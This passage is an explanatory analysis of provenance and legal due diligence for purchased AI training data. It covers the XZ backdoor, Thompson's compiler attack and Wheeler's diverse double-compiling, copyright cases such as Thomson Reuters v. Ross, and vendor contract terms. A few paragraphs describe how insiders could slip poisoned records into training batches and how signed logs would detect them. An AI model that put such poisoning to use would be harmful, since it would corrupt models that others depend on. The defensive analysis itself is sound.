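Lasse Collin had maintained XZ for years as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending small, harmless improvements. The following spring, people whose email addresses appeared nowhere else online began to complain about slow progress and press Collin to share control. Collin, who had mentioned long-term mental health problems, gave in. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a first release, according to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). That July, Jia Tan asked Google's automated testing service for open-source software to switch off a feature that the attack would later use. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues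 explain in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) that the request was accepted quickly because it came from a recognised maintainer.

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added files containing hidden machine code to the project's test inputs, many of which are deliberately damaged to test how the program handles them. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. The release archive, which Linux distributors download, contained an altered build script that was not in the public code repository. When a distributor built XZ for a Debian-type or Red Hat-type system, the script extracted the hidden code and put it into the finished library. On systems where the remote login program loads that library, anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands without logging in.

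Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that failed logins were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and traced the delay to XZ. He publicly warned about it on 29 March, when the backdoored version had reached few systems beyond pre-release ones. Replying in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Liguori (2024) advised against trusting even the older archives, because the attacker had the signing key.

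The signature was genuine here too. Feross Aboukhadijeh of the security firm Socket told Duo that the attacker was "the person who was legitimately authorized to publish". An SBOM would have helped only after the discovery, by showing who had the bad version.

Several controls could have exposed the difference between the repository and the archive. A hosted server that built the archive from the repository would have left out the altered script. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, recommends archives that anyone can regenerate, so that reviewers can focus on the source code. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes isolating build phases from one another, which would have kept the code in the test files out of the library.

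Comparing builds reveals a fault only if the fault gets into one of them. Malka tried a rebuild on the real backdoor by building the library twice, once from each source. The two copies were identical because the backdoor checked what kind of system it was on and did not install itself in the NixOS build. The copies differed, at 258 and 210 kilobytes, only after Malka changed a setting to imitate a Red Hat build.

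Building from the repository would not have helped if Jia Tan had put the altered script there too. Even then, isolating the build phases would have kept the hidden code out of the library. Lins and colleagues suggest mandatory peer review, in which a second person reads each change before it goes in, and identity checks for new maintainers, though they note that an attacker can steal an identity or bribe its owner. Even a careful reviewer would have had trouble with the test files. The project's notes had long explained that people made many of them by hand, so there was "no better 'source code' than the files themselves".

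### A fault that is in no source code

At least the XZ backdoor was somewhere in the published files. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a program can have a backdoor even when all the source code is clean. The trick relies on the fact that a compiler is itself a program, and that people usually compile a new version of it with the old one. It takes three steps:

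1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once, installs the resulting compiler, and restores the original source code.

The installed compiler adds the backdoor when it compiles a new compiler from clean source code, so reading the source code won't reveal it. Recompiling doesn't help either, and two people who compare their builds will find them identical if both used the bad compiler. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not entirely create themselves.

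Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered with a test that checks the suspect compiler, A, using a second compiler, T, from an independent source. If A was produced by compiling its own source code with itself, the tester first uses T to compile that source code, which gives a new compiler, B. B's machine code differs from A's because T translates differently, but B should behave as A's source code prescribes. The tester then uses B to compile A's source code again, which gives compiler C.

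If A corresponds to its source code, A and C are identical, because both were compiled from the same source code by compilers that behave alike. If A has Thompson's backdoor, C differs from A, because T did not put the backdoor into B, so B did not put it into C. T can have faults, as long as it doesn't have a matching backdoor aimed at A. The test requires that compiling the same thing twice gives the same result. A match proves that A corresponds to its source code, but somebody still has to read that code.

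### What carries over to a dataset

| Software practice | Closest equivalent for data | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM | A list of the sources and drafting models | Software can recognise many components in a finished program, but rarely the source of a reworded answer |
| Signed build record | A log that the annotation platform signs for each record | The platform receives the text but cannot tell where the freelancer got it |
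| Reproducible build | Running the drafting model again | Nobody can remake human writing, and model output needs every setting |
| Wheeler's second compiler | None | Two models write different answers to the same prompt |
| Self-attestation | The vendor's signed statement | It doesn't; the signer can be sincere and wrong in both cases |

The comparison with software fails most seriously in the second row. SLSA defines source as something that people directly wrote or reviewed, and traces a program's history back no further. Stopping there is sensible for software because other people can read and test source code no matter who wrote it. With the 30,000 freelancer records, the developer's main doubt is whether a person wrote them at all, and a build record would start too late to settle that. Like XZ's handmade test files, the records have no earlier source from which they could be rebuilt.

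A signed log can still protect against an attack like the one on SolarWinds. If an intruder slipped poisoned records into a batch as the annotation firm's software exported it, the firm could hash and sign the bad batch without knowing. The developer can detect the added records if the annotation platform hashes each answer when the freelancer submits it and includes the hash in the daily log, whose own hash goes to the developer that evening. Editors rejected some of the freelancers' records in the first batch but rewrote none, so each of the 3,600 records from the firm's own freelancers should exactly match a logged submission. Software can check them all in seconds. The developer cannot check the partner's 2,400 records this way unless the partner used the same platform.

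The XZ backdoor shows why a firm should not rely on a worker's good history. A freelancer promoted to editor after a year of honest work is well placed to plant poisoned records. The firm should make sure nobody approves their own work, and assign reviewers at random so that accomplices cannot choose each other's records.

The 20,000 machine-drafted records are the only ones anyone could remake. A language model writes by repeatedly calculating a probability for each possible next token and drawing one at random, using a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed. With the same model, prompts, settings, seed, software and hardware, the draft can come out identical. If the firm logs all of these, the developer can pick drafts at random and have them run again. If 5% of the drafts came from somewhere else, a check of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one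 of them.

This works best with a model that the firm runs on its own machines. A commercial provider may change or retire a model, may not let customers set the seed, and may get slightly different numerical results depending on how many other requests its servers are handling. The drafts in the running example came from "a leading commercial model", so an exact rerun is probably impossible even once the firm names the model. The provider's request logs would have to serve as evidence instead. If the firm has to redraft the first 4,000 records anyway, the developer can ask it to log every setting and use a model with downloadable weights, though the drafts might be worse. The firm should also keep each draft as it was before editing, because a rerun can reproduce only the model's part of the work.

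## Establishing that the vendor may sell the data

A signed log can show that a freelancer typed a record on 9 October, but the freelancer may have copied someone else's work. Ross Intelligence, a legal start-up, bought a training dataset with roughly this defect and was sued over it. The case led to the first US appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The court papers show in unusual detail what a buyer could have found out before paying.

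### Ross buys 25,000 memos

Ross wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, the company needed questions paired with good and bad answers. It asked to license Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Anyone may copy court opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of each point of law that its editors add.

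Ross then ordered the data from LegalEase Solutions, a legal research firm with a Westlaw subscription, for over $1 million. LegalEase and a subcontractor, Morae Global, wrote about 25,000 memos. According to Montgomery-Reeves's appeal court opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. LegalEase had given its lawyers a guide to writing questions this way, with an instruction not to just copy and paste. It also used a text-scraping bot for a time.

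Thomson Reuters noticed the project in its own usage data. According to its *Complaint* (2020), LegalEase's usage averaged about 6,000 searches, views and downloads a month until July 2017, then climbed to about 236,000. Thomson Reuters closed the account in January 2018 and sued Ross in May 2020. Ross shut down in early 2021, saying the lawsuit had kept it from raising money.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of the dispute to a jury in 2023 but later changed his mind. Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with the matching memo questions and court opinions, and held that Ross had infringed 2,243 of them. Ross's main defence was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. It helped Ross that headnotes are not very creative and that its customers never saw them. Bibas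 gave more weight to Ross's use of the headnotes to build a commercial rival to Westlaw, and to the possible harm to a market for AI training data. Thomson Reuters had cited Ross's own payment to LegalEase as evidence that such a market could exist.

The Third Circuit heard the appeal on 11 June 2026 and upheld the ruling on 29 September. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express the idea. The district court still has to decide damages, the claims over thousands of other headnotes, and whether some of the copyrights have expired.

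It is unclear how much this matters to chatbot developers. Bibas limited the 2025 ruling to AI that does not generate text, and later that year two federal judges in California found that training generative models on books was fair use in the cases before them. But a developer whose product competes with the copied source is probably in much the same position as Ross, whatever kind of model it trains.

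The appeal also left open how far a buyer is liable for its vendor's copying, because Ross did not contest that point. But a buyer makes its own copies when it stores and processes the data, and Bibas (2023), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, treated those copies as possible direct infringement, which does not require knowledge. Innocent infringement can reduce damages, but Bibas denied Ross that reduction because Westlaw's headnotes carry a copyright notice, though a buyer of reworded headnotes may never see it.

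### What Ross could have found out

The most useful document was the guide that instructed the workers. A buyer that asked for it would have learned that the questions came from headnotes, which Ross already knew it could not license. LegalEase's Westlaw contract would have settled whether LegalEase could sell the data, since it barred subscribers from selling Westlaw data in bulk or as a component of something else. Ross said it never saw that contract. It did know something about Westlaw's terms, because an investor sent it a copy and a Ross executive posed as an individual lawyer to read them. Ross said much of this evidence dates from after its dealings with LegalEase.

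Ross had no Westlaw access, but it could have asked an outside law firm to compare a sample of the memos with Westlaw's headnotes. During the lawsuit, Ross's expert paired each question with the most similar headnote and scored how close they were. If the 2,243 copied headnotes were spread over as many memos, about 9% of the memos were affected, and a random sample of 50 would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A reader can therefore sometimes spot missing rights without any paperwork, but only by guessing which original to compare the data with.

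Ross argued that it could not have supervised LegalEase's work, and offered evidence that LegalEase was secretive and resisted micromanagement. Such evidence may help a buyer in court, but a buyer who notices this behavior before a purchase has reason to find another vendor.

Asking the vendor whether it may sell the data is the better policy, as long as the buyer walks away from a bad answer. A buyer that doesn't ask is still exposed to direct infringement, the claim on which Ross lost. A cautious lawyer might advise against asking because some other claims depend partly on what the buyer knew. Thomson Reuters made two such claims against Ross, accusing it of contributing to LegalEase's infringement and of inducing LegalEase to break its contract.

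### Licences further up the chain

For any record that adapts an existing text, the buyer should see the licence for that text and check that it covers AI training and lets the vendor pass that right on to the buyer. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a separate database right protects a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data, usually for 15 years. This right can apply to plain facts, so a vendor that pays freelancers to reword 5,000 entries from a European product database may still infringe it.

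A licence can also be real but too narrow. Alexi, which makes legal research software, licensed case law from Fastcase, a legal publisher. Alexi originally supplied legal memos reviewed by people, according to Fastcase and its co-parties in *Counter-Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). It later offered an AI research platform that customers use directly. Fastcase argues that the licence allowed internal research for the memos and ruled out commercial or competing uses. Alexi maintains that its research is still internal, that it has never competed with Fastcase, and that Fastcase had accepted what it was doing. Alexi filed its *Opposition to Counter-Defendants' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) on 23 June, after each side had asked the judge to decide the contract dispute without a trial.

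Whoever wins, the parties are spending a great deal on a dispute over the meaning of "internal research purposes". A data buyer should look for phrases like this in the vendor's licences and get the original owner to confirm in writing that the planned use is allowed. The confirmation should cover training, selling access to the trained model, and any possible competition with the owner.

### What the workers signed

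In the United States, a freelancer normally owns the copyright in a text until signing it over in writing. Calling the text a "work made for hire" in the contract is not always enough, because only certain kinds of commissioned freelance work qualify, so the contract should also contain an outright assignment. German law does not allow authors to transfer copyright itself, so a German freelancer has to grant a broad exclusive licence instead.

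Buyers should check when the workers' rights in the data transfer to the vendor. Some freelance platforms' standard terms pass rights to the client only after payment, so a vendor that hasn't paid its workers in full may not own the rights it is selling. If the worker signed with a subcontractor, the subcontractor needs a contract that transfers the rights to the vendor.

Text generated by a model may have no copyright to assign, since US law requires a human author. People who edit that text may own their changes, so they need to sign assignments as well.

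### Text from another company's model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models. Licences for downloadable models vary. DeepSeek's terms for R1 expressly allow training on its output, while Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's output to begin that model's name with "Llama". The buyer should check the terms in force when the vendor used the model.

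The vendor accepted the model provider's terms, and the developer may be bound too if it has its own account with the provider. Even without an account, the developer could face a claim like the one Thomson Reuters made over LegalEase's contract. In 2023 Judge Bibas held that copyright law displaced the claim based on the clause against bulk copying and resale, but he let the claims over bots and shared passwords go ahead. It is hard to predict how a court would classify a ban on training. Getting the provider's written permission or using a model with a permissive licence avoids the question.

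### Personal data, including the workers' own

If records contain information about identifiable people, the buyer should ask what those people were told and on what legal basis the vendor collected the information. European law generally requires a company that obtains personal data from someone other than the people it describes to inform those people, and limits reuse for purposes incompatible with the original one. The buyer can't rely much on a vendor's claim to have consent without seeing the wording people agreed to.

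The logs that prove human authorship are also personal data. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria over Outlier, the company's platform for freelancers. Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and that workers must repeatedly submit to identity checks with face video, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026) reports that noyb also alleges that tracking pixels from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook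 ran while people worked.

Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), no regulator had established wrongdoing by early November.

The complaints are a problem for a buyer that wants keystroke logs, because a regulator that found the logging unlawful could order the vendor to delete the buyer's main evidence that humans wrote the data. In Europe, consent alone is a weak legal basis for the logging when workers lose the job if they refuse. Checking authorship does not require advertising pixels or any recording outside the task window. The buyer should ask to see the vendor's privacy notice and deletion schedule, and leave the raw logs with the vendor unless a dispute arises.

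### Records of closed companies

In 2026, vendors were buying the emails and chats of defunct start-ups as records of real work. Such archives have most of these problems at once. A closed company can sell only what it owned. It probably owned the copyright in its employees' work emails, but not in the messages its customers and suppliers sent, and its confidentiality agreements may outlast it. If each of 100 employees exchanged messages with 50 different outsiders, the archive contains messages from 5,000 people who never dealt with the buyer and probably don't know about the sale. Employees may also have mentioned an illness or a pay dispute in messages meant for colleagues. Deleting names doesn't fully protect them, because former colleagues can often still tell who wrote what.

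The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dealt with a similar sale in 2000, when it sued the bankrupt toy retailer Toysmart for offering to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Congress later provided for an ombudsman to advise bankruptcy courts on sales of consumers' data that conflict with a company's privacy policy. That measure does little to protect employees, and many start-ups close without going to court. A developer that still wants such records should get the employees' written consent and leave out correspondence with outsiders.

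### What a buyer can lose

US copyright law allows statutory damages, which do not depend on proof of loss, of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. The total therefore depends on how works are counted. If each of the 2,243 headnotes were a separate work, the minimum would be about $1.7 million, compared with the "over a million dollars" that Ross is known to have paid for the memos. If all of Westlaw were one compilation, the maximum would be $150,000.

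A buyer may also have to delete the data. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and to destroy the pirated files, but not its models.

Regulators have ordered companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and used their photos to develop it. The FTC's 2021 order required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, and any model or algorithm developed even partly with face data it had taken from users without proper consent. A 2023 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its face recognition system and the algorithms built on them, and to tell third parties that had received the images to do the same. Both orders were settlements about face recognition, so they are only a rough guide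 to what would happen with text.

A vendor's indemnity can cover financial losses but cannot restore a deleted model. The developer should therefore keep a copy of the model from before training on the purchased data, and store each batch of that data separately, so that it can retrain without any records the vendor had no right to sell.

### Checking the title to the first batch

In the running example, the vendor has now named its partner and the drafting model. A chain-of-title check traces the rights in each record from the author to the developer. Because the vendor keeps its freelancers' real names secret, an outside lawyer compares the signed contracts with the list of pseudonyms. The findings are illustrative.

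| Part of batch 1 | What the documents show | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 records from the vendor's own freelancers | All 36 signed, but two did so a week after starting, and the form covers only later work; they had already written 60 records | Have both sign an assignment for the 60 |
| 2,400 records from the partner | The writers assigned their rights to the partner, whose contract passes them on only after payment; the vendor has not paid, and the partner kept no keystroke logs | Reject |
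| 4,000 machine drafts | A commercial model wrote them, and its terms forbid training competing models; the developer sells a chatbot | Require the provider's written permission or new drafts |

The vendor has not paid the partner because the developer is withholding its own payment. An escrow agent could solve that by releasing $24,000 once the partner signs over the rights. But the developer would still have to treat the 2,400 records as the output of an unknown model whose terms nobody can check. For later batches, the partner's freelancers should work on the vendor's platform and assign their rights directly to the vendor.

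Redrafting the 4,000 machine-drafted records with a permissively licensed model is probably quicker than waiting for permission. For now, the developer has clear rights to 3,540 of the first 10,000 records.

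## Writing the warranties and remedies

The chain-of-title check relied on documents, some of which may be false. The contract determines who bears the loss if they are. A warranty is a promise that a fact is true, and breaking it entitles the buyer to a remedy such as a refund. An indemnity is a promise to bear the loss from stated events, usually claims by third parties. A liability cap is the most that one party can owe the other.

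### Published terms

Large developers and vendors negotiate their contracts in private, but several companies publish their starting terms, and a small buyer may get nothing better. Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024) applies to any customer that has not signed a separate agreement. Appen, an Australian annotation firm, has a blank template of its *Master Services Agreement* (2021) on the British government's procurement site. Defined.ai's *Data License Agreement* (2022) covers ready-made datasets, which the customer may use but does not own.

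Two buyers, Anthropic and Google, also publish their terms, each in an *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024). Both agreements cover services of all kinds, but Anthropic's has a clause on crowd work, so the company evidently had data vendors in mind.

| Terms | Promise about the data | Time to object | Liability cap | Are indemnities under the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, February 2024 | None; output comes "as is" | 60 days to dispute a fee | Six months' fees | Yes |
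| Appen, September 2021 | Work meets industry standards, for 90 days | Five business days | Twelve months' fees | Yes |
| Defined.ai, November 2022 | None, not even that it owns the data | None stated | Amount paid | Yes |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Meets the specification; no "malicious code" | No fixed period; pays only for accepted work | Contract price | No |
| Google, January 2024 | Same as Anthropic's | Ten business days | $1 million or twelve months' fees, whichever is greater | No |

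Scale's published terms give developers no warranty against careless work, and they also exclude liability for "any data inaccuracy". The older *[Legacy] Scale Product Terms* (2023) gave as a reason that Scale "cannot control the quality of Output" from remote workers. The current *Scale Product Terms* (2025) do not promise quality either.

Appen's five days is little time to check a batch of 10,000 records, since one person who spends three minutes on each record gets through about 800. The buyer also accepts the work by making "productive use" of it, which might include training a model to find out whether the data is any good. A buyer that plans such a test should have the contract state that test training is not acceptance. After acceptance, the buyer has 90 days from the work to report a breach, and the only remedy is for Appen to redo the work or, if it can't, refund the fee for the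 faulty part.

Google's terms avoid this problem with one sentence stating that acceptance does not reduce the warranties. If Google's inspectors miss a defect, Google can still claim for it later. This is the most valuable sentence for a data buyer to copy, because inspection cannot detect several of the defects that matter.

Other clauses in the buyers' terms fit data less well. The term "malicious code" comes from software contracts, and a vendor could argue that a poisoned record isn't code and has no effect until someone trains on it. A developer worried about poisoned records should name them in the specification. Google also requires contractors to use only their own employees unless the order permits otherwise, so an annotation firm that relies on freelancers would be in breach without that permission.

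The vendors' indemnities have exceptions that are easy to overlook. Scale covers only claims over US intellectual property, and excludes those arising from services "performed according to Customer specifications". Annotation firms nearly always follow the customer's instructions, so a broad reading of that exception would leave little of the indemnity. Anthropic and Google have a narrower exception for claims that arise from their own written instructions. A buyer whose instructions forbid copying is fairly safe under that wording.

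A buyer that pays extra for exclusive data should check who else may use it. Scale's terms give customers ownership of the output but let Scale use it to improve its own products, including its models. When Appen assigns the copyright in work to a customer, it still keeps a permanent licence to use and distribute that work.

Scale's terms also void any conditions on the customer's purchase order, and Anthropic's terms void any conditions on the contractor's invoice. If each side sends its own terms and neither objects, a court may have to decide which apply. Signing one document that replaces both sets of terms costs much less than litigation.

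### The law that fills the gaps

The law supplies some of the terms that a contract leaves out. In the United States, those terms depend largely on whether a dataset counts as goods. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state except Louisiana has enacted in some form, governs sales of goods, meaning things that are movable at the time of sale. Bexis (2023), a lawyer who blogs about product liability, notes that most courts exclude "general intangibles" from this definition.

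Software is the closest precedent. Courts have generally treated it as goods, according to *Uniform Commercial Code & Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*, although licences usually fall outside the Code because they transfer no ownership. If a deal includes services, courts ask whether the goods or the services predominate. Gottlieb noted in *Installation Failure* (2015) that the US Supreme Court had never ruled on whether software is a good or a service.

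California has had a statutory rule for such mixed deals since 2024. *Cal. Com. Code § 2106* defines a hybrid transaction as a sale of goods combined with services, a lease of other goods, or a sale, lease or licence of other property. Under *Commercial Code section 2102* (Public.Law), Article 2 applies to the whole deal if the goods predominate. Otherwise, only its rules about the goods themselves apply. This helps a data buyer only if part of the deal counts as goods.

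The running purchase could count as either goods or a service. Most of the price pays for people to write and edit to order, which looks like a service, and the law usually requires only reasonable care from a service provider. But a federal appeals court treated custom software as goods in a 1998 case, summarised in LexPlug's *Micro Data Base Systems, Inc., Cross-Appellee v. Dharma Systems, Inc*. A chapter on technology contracts from National Academies Press advises the parties to name the body of law that applies, so that a court does not have to choose it later.

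If Article 2 applies, the data must match the vendor's description and any sample that formed part of the bargain. A vendor that regularly sells such data also implicitly promises that it is fit for its ordinary purpose. If the vendor knows what the buyer wants the data for and that the buyer is relying on its judgement, the data must also suit that purpose. An "as is" clause normally removes these two implied warranties, but not the vendor's express description.

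The buyer may inspect the goods before accepting them. After acceptance, it must report a defect within a reasonable time after it discovered or should have discovered the problem, or it loses every remedy. It can still revoke its acceptance if the defect substantially reduces the value of the goods and was hard to discover beforehand. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Revocation of Acceptance in Whole or in Part* requires it to do so before the goods change substantially for any reason other than their own defects. Training leaves the file unchanged, so a developer can probably still revoke after training, but it would have to return or delete data it has already benefited from. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-608* gives a buyer that revokes the same rights as one that rejected the goods at the start. Those rights include a refund.

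The Code's main weakness for buyers of data with hidden defects is its time limit on lawsuits. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Statute of Limitations in Contracts for Sale*, a buyer must sue within four years of delivery, even if it did not know about the defect. The parties can shorten this period to as little as one year but cannot extend it. The only exception is for a warranty that explicitly extends to future performance, in which case the four years start when the buyer discovers or should have discovered the breach.

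Art buyers have tested this exception, and their cases are a good analogy because a forged painting, like chatbot text sold as human writing, doesn't change after the sale. A federal court in Hawaii held that a dealer's warranty of authenticity extended to future performance, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's notes on the statute. Two federal appeals courts decided the opposite about paintings in 1988 and 1990. A data buyer should not count on the Hawaii court's more generous reading.

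If the vendor is foreign, the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods may apply. It applies by default when the parties have their places of business in different member countries, which include the United States and most large economies but not the United Kingdom or India. *To Boldly Go, Part II* (Hayward, 2021) argues that the Convention can govern trade in data, although its drafters had physical goods in mind. It does not cover contracts that consist mainly of labour or other services, so the running purchase again raises the question of whether it is mainly for services.

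Under the convention, a buyer must report a defect within a reasonable time of when it discovered the defect or should have discovered it, and no later than two years after the handover, unless the contract has a different guarantee period. A vendor cannot rely on either limit if it knew of the defect, or could not have been unaware of it, and did not disclose it. The convention sets no deadline for suing, so in a New York case described by the Commercial Division Blog (2015), the court applied the Code's four years. A buyer may need to meet both the convention's deadline for reporting the defect and the Code's deadline for suing.

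Scale and Appen exclude the convention by name. Anthropic and Google choose California law without mentioning the convention. US courts generally hold that choosing a state's law does not exclude it, because the convention is part of that law.

In 2021, the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute, two associations of judges, academics and practising lawyers, adopted a set of rules written for data. ALI/ELI's *Principles for a Data Economy* (2023) sets default terms that resemble the Code's. Data must match descriptions and samples, suit a purpose the supplier knows the recipient is relying on it to meet, and, if the supplier trades in such data, have the quality one could reasonably expect. The recipient must also be able to use the data rightfully at the time of supply, and the supplier must cooperate in meeting legal requirements. A later change that makes the use wrongful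 does not by itself give the recipient a claim.

These principles are not law. They leave remedies to the applicable law, and the parties' own agreement overrides them, so an "as is" clause cancels the promises of quality. They are most useful as a checklist, or as a reference for an arbitrator when the contract doesn't cover an issue.

UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, is working on similar rules. According to *UN Model Clauses on Data Contracts*, by the law firm E+H, the draft uses the quality the parties agreed on as the standard, or reasonable expectations if they agreed on none. The draft was in its fifth revision by August, when UNCITRAL's *The “passive” provision of data* (2026) prepared the working group for more talks in October.

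### A $4 million loss

In the running example, suppose the developer accepts all five batches and pays the whole $500,000 on the last delivery. Eight months later, it discovers that freelancers used a chatbot to reword a US publisher's repair manuals in 3,000 of the records. The model now repeats recognisable passages and gives outdated instructions. Retraining costs $1 million, repairing the product that uses the model $1.5 million, and settling the publisher's copyright claim another $1.5 million. (All figures are illustrative.) At $10 a record, the developer paid $30,000 for the faulty data.

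| Terms | What the developer might recover | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $0 to $500,000 | Whether the six months run back from the delivery or from the publisher's claim; whether the work followed "Customer specifications" |
| Appen | Up to $500,000 | When the claim arrives, because the cap counts only payments in the twelve months before it |
| Defined.ai | $0 to $500,000 | Whether training an outside model on the data is a combination that cancels the indemnity |
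| Anthropic | About $1.5 million to $2 million | Whether retraining and repair are direct or consequential losses |
| Google | About $1.5 million to $2.5 million | The same |
| Article 2 with no caps or disclaimers | Up to $4 million | Whether the data counts as goods, and whether the vendor could foresee the losses |

Under all three vendors' terms, the money would go towards the publisher's claim. The developer would get nothing for retraining or repair, because Scale and Defined.ai give no warranty and Appen's expired after 90 days. Even within the 90 days, Appen would only have had to redo the 3,000 records or refund $30,000. If the publisher first made its claim five months after the discovery, Appen's cap would be zero, because it is based on recent fees and the developer would have paid 13 months earlier. A buyer should tie the cap to the total contract price instead.

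Under Anthropic's and Google's terms, the vendor pays the publisher's $1.5 million in full because the cap does not apply to indemnities. The developer's own loss is harder to recover because both companies exclude consequential losses, roughly those that follow from the buyer's particular circumstances and not from the defect alone. If a court treats the costs of retraining and repair as consequential, the developer recovers only the roughly $30,000 it overpaid. If the court treats them as direct losses, the developer recovers up to the cap, which is $500,000 under Anthropic's terms and $1 million under Google's.

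The developer could also argue that the cost of retraining falls outside the cap. These indemnities cover losses "in connection with" a third-party claim, which may include retraining if the settlement obliges the developer to remove the manuals from its model. That would raise the total to $3 million under Anthropic's terms and $3.5 million under Google's. To avoid relying on a judge's reading of "in connection with," the contract should list the costs that count as direct loss: replacing the data, retraining, testing, and repairing products.

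The last row of the table shows that a buyer may be better off with no written limits than with a vendor's standard terms. But the buyer would have to prove its losses and show that the vendor had reason to expect them. If the deal counts as a service, the buyer would probably also have to prove that the vendor was careless.

Anthropic's and Google's liability caps do not apply to fraud. The vendors' terms have no such exception, but California's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, though it can for an ordinary breach. A developer could therefore claim more than the cap if the vendor knew that its freelancers were using chatbots and signed anyway, but proving what the vendor knew is difficult without its internal messages.

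### The vendor's case for promising little

A vendor that passes two-thirds of the price on to its workers keeps about $167,000 of the $500,000 to cover its other costs and any profit. One $4 million claim would equal what it keeps from 24 such orders. Even a 1-in-100 chance of such a claim would add an average of $40,000 to the cost of each order, and a sensible vendor would include that in its price. Appen's template states that its prices reflect its cap. That statement serves Appen's interests, but it is probably true.

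The vendor also has little influence over the size of the loss. The developer chooses the model, decides how much to test it, and knows how many customers will use it. The same faulty records might set a research group back a week and cost a large company millions. A developer that could pass the whole loss on to the vendor would have less reason to test before release.

These are good arguments against promising results, but not against promising how the work was done. Scale's old statement that it cannot control the quality of remote workers' output is unconvincing, because a vendor chooses its workers, sets their pay and usually runs the platform they work on. It can prevent cheating more cheaply than a customer can detect it.

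Warranties can also ease the used-car problem, because careful vendors can make promises that careless ones cannot afford. Suppose a vendor must refund the full $500,000 if it breaks its promises about the work, and that 1% of careful vendors and 20% of careless ones break them. Offering the refund costs a careful vendor $5,000 on average and a careless one $100,000. Refusing to offer it is therefore a reason for suspicion, but not proof of carelessness, since a careful vendor may be short of cash.

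### Promises about process

For the running purchase, a reasonable set of warranties in plain words would be:

1. People wrote all the text in the 30,000 records marked "freelancer". No language model produced or reworded any of it, except for spelling corrections by the tool named in the schedule.
2. The vendor drafted the other 20,000 records only with the model and version named in the schedule, and has disclosed any fine-tuning of that model.
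3. Only the vendor and the subcontractors named in the schedule worked on the records. The vendor will get written consent before adding another, and is responsible for what they all do.
4. Every worker assigned the rights in the work before starting, and no unpaid fee stands in the way of the transfer.
5. The vendor logged each record as the work took place, and will keep the logs for five years.

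Some vendors' standard terms contradict this list. Terms published by Toloka (2025), a Dutch annotation firm, let it combine human work with software and models at its own discretion and hire subcontractors without asking the customer. A customer that signed those terms unchanged would have trouble complaining about machine-generated text. It would also have to indemnify Toloka against third-party claims over the customer's use of the output.

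Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Open AI Model Development*, a template for sharing data with makers of openly licensed models, shows where such warranties can go. It provides the data "as is", but an optional schedule has space for the data's provenance and for certifications that override this disclaimer. This layout lets a vendor keep its general disclaimer and still make a few firm promises.

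The template's promise about rights is weaker, because the provider states only that it "is not aware" of restrictions on the data. Under similar wording, a vendor in the $4 million example that never opened its keystroke logs could truthfully say it was not aware of any chatbot use. The five warranties above therefore apply whether or not the vendor knew the facts.

No vendor can expect the first warranty to hold for every record, though. If 1% of the freelancers' records break the rule, 300 records are faulty. The remedy should allow for some faults. The vendor could replace or refund each faulty record up to an agreed share, say 2%, and above that the developer could reject the batch and recover its direct losses up to the cap. A vendor is more likely to sign this than to accept unlimited liability for any faulty record.

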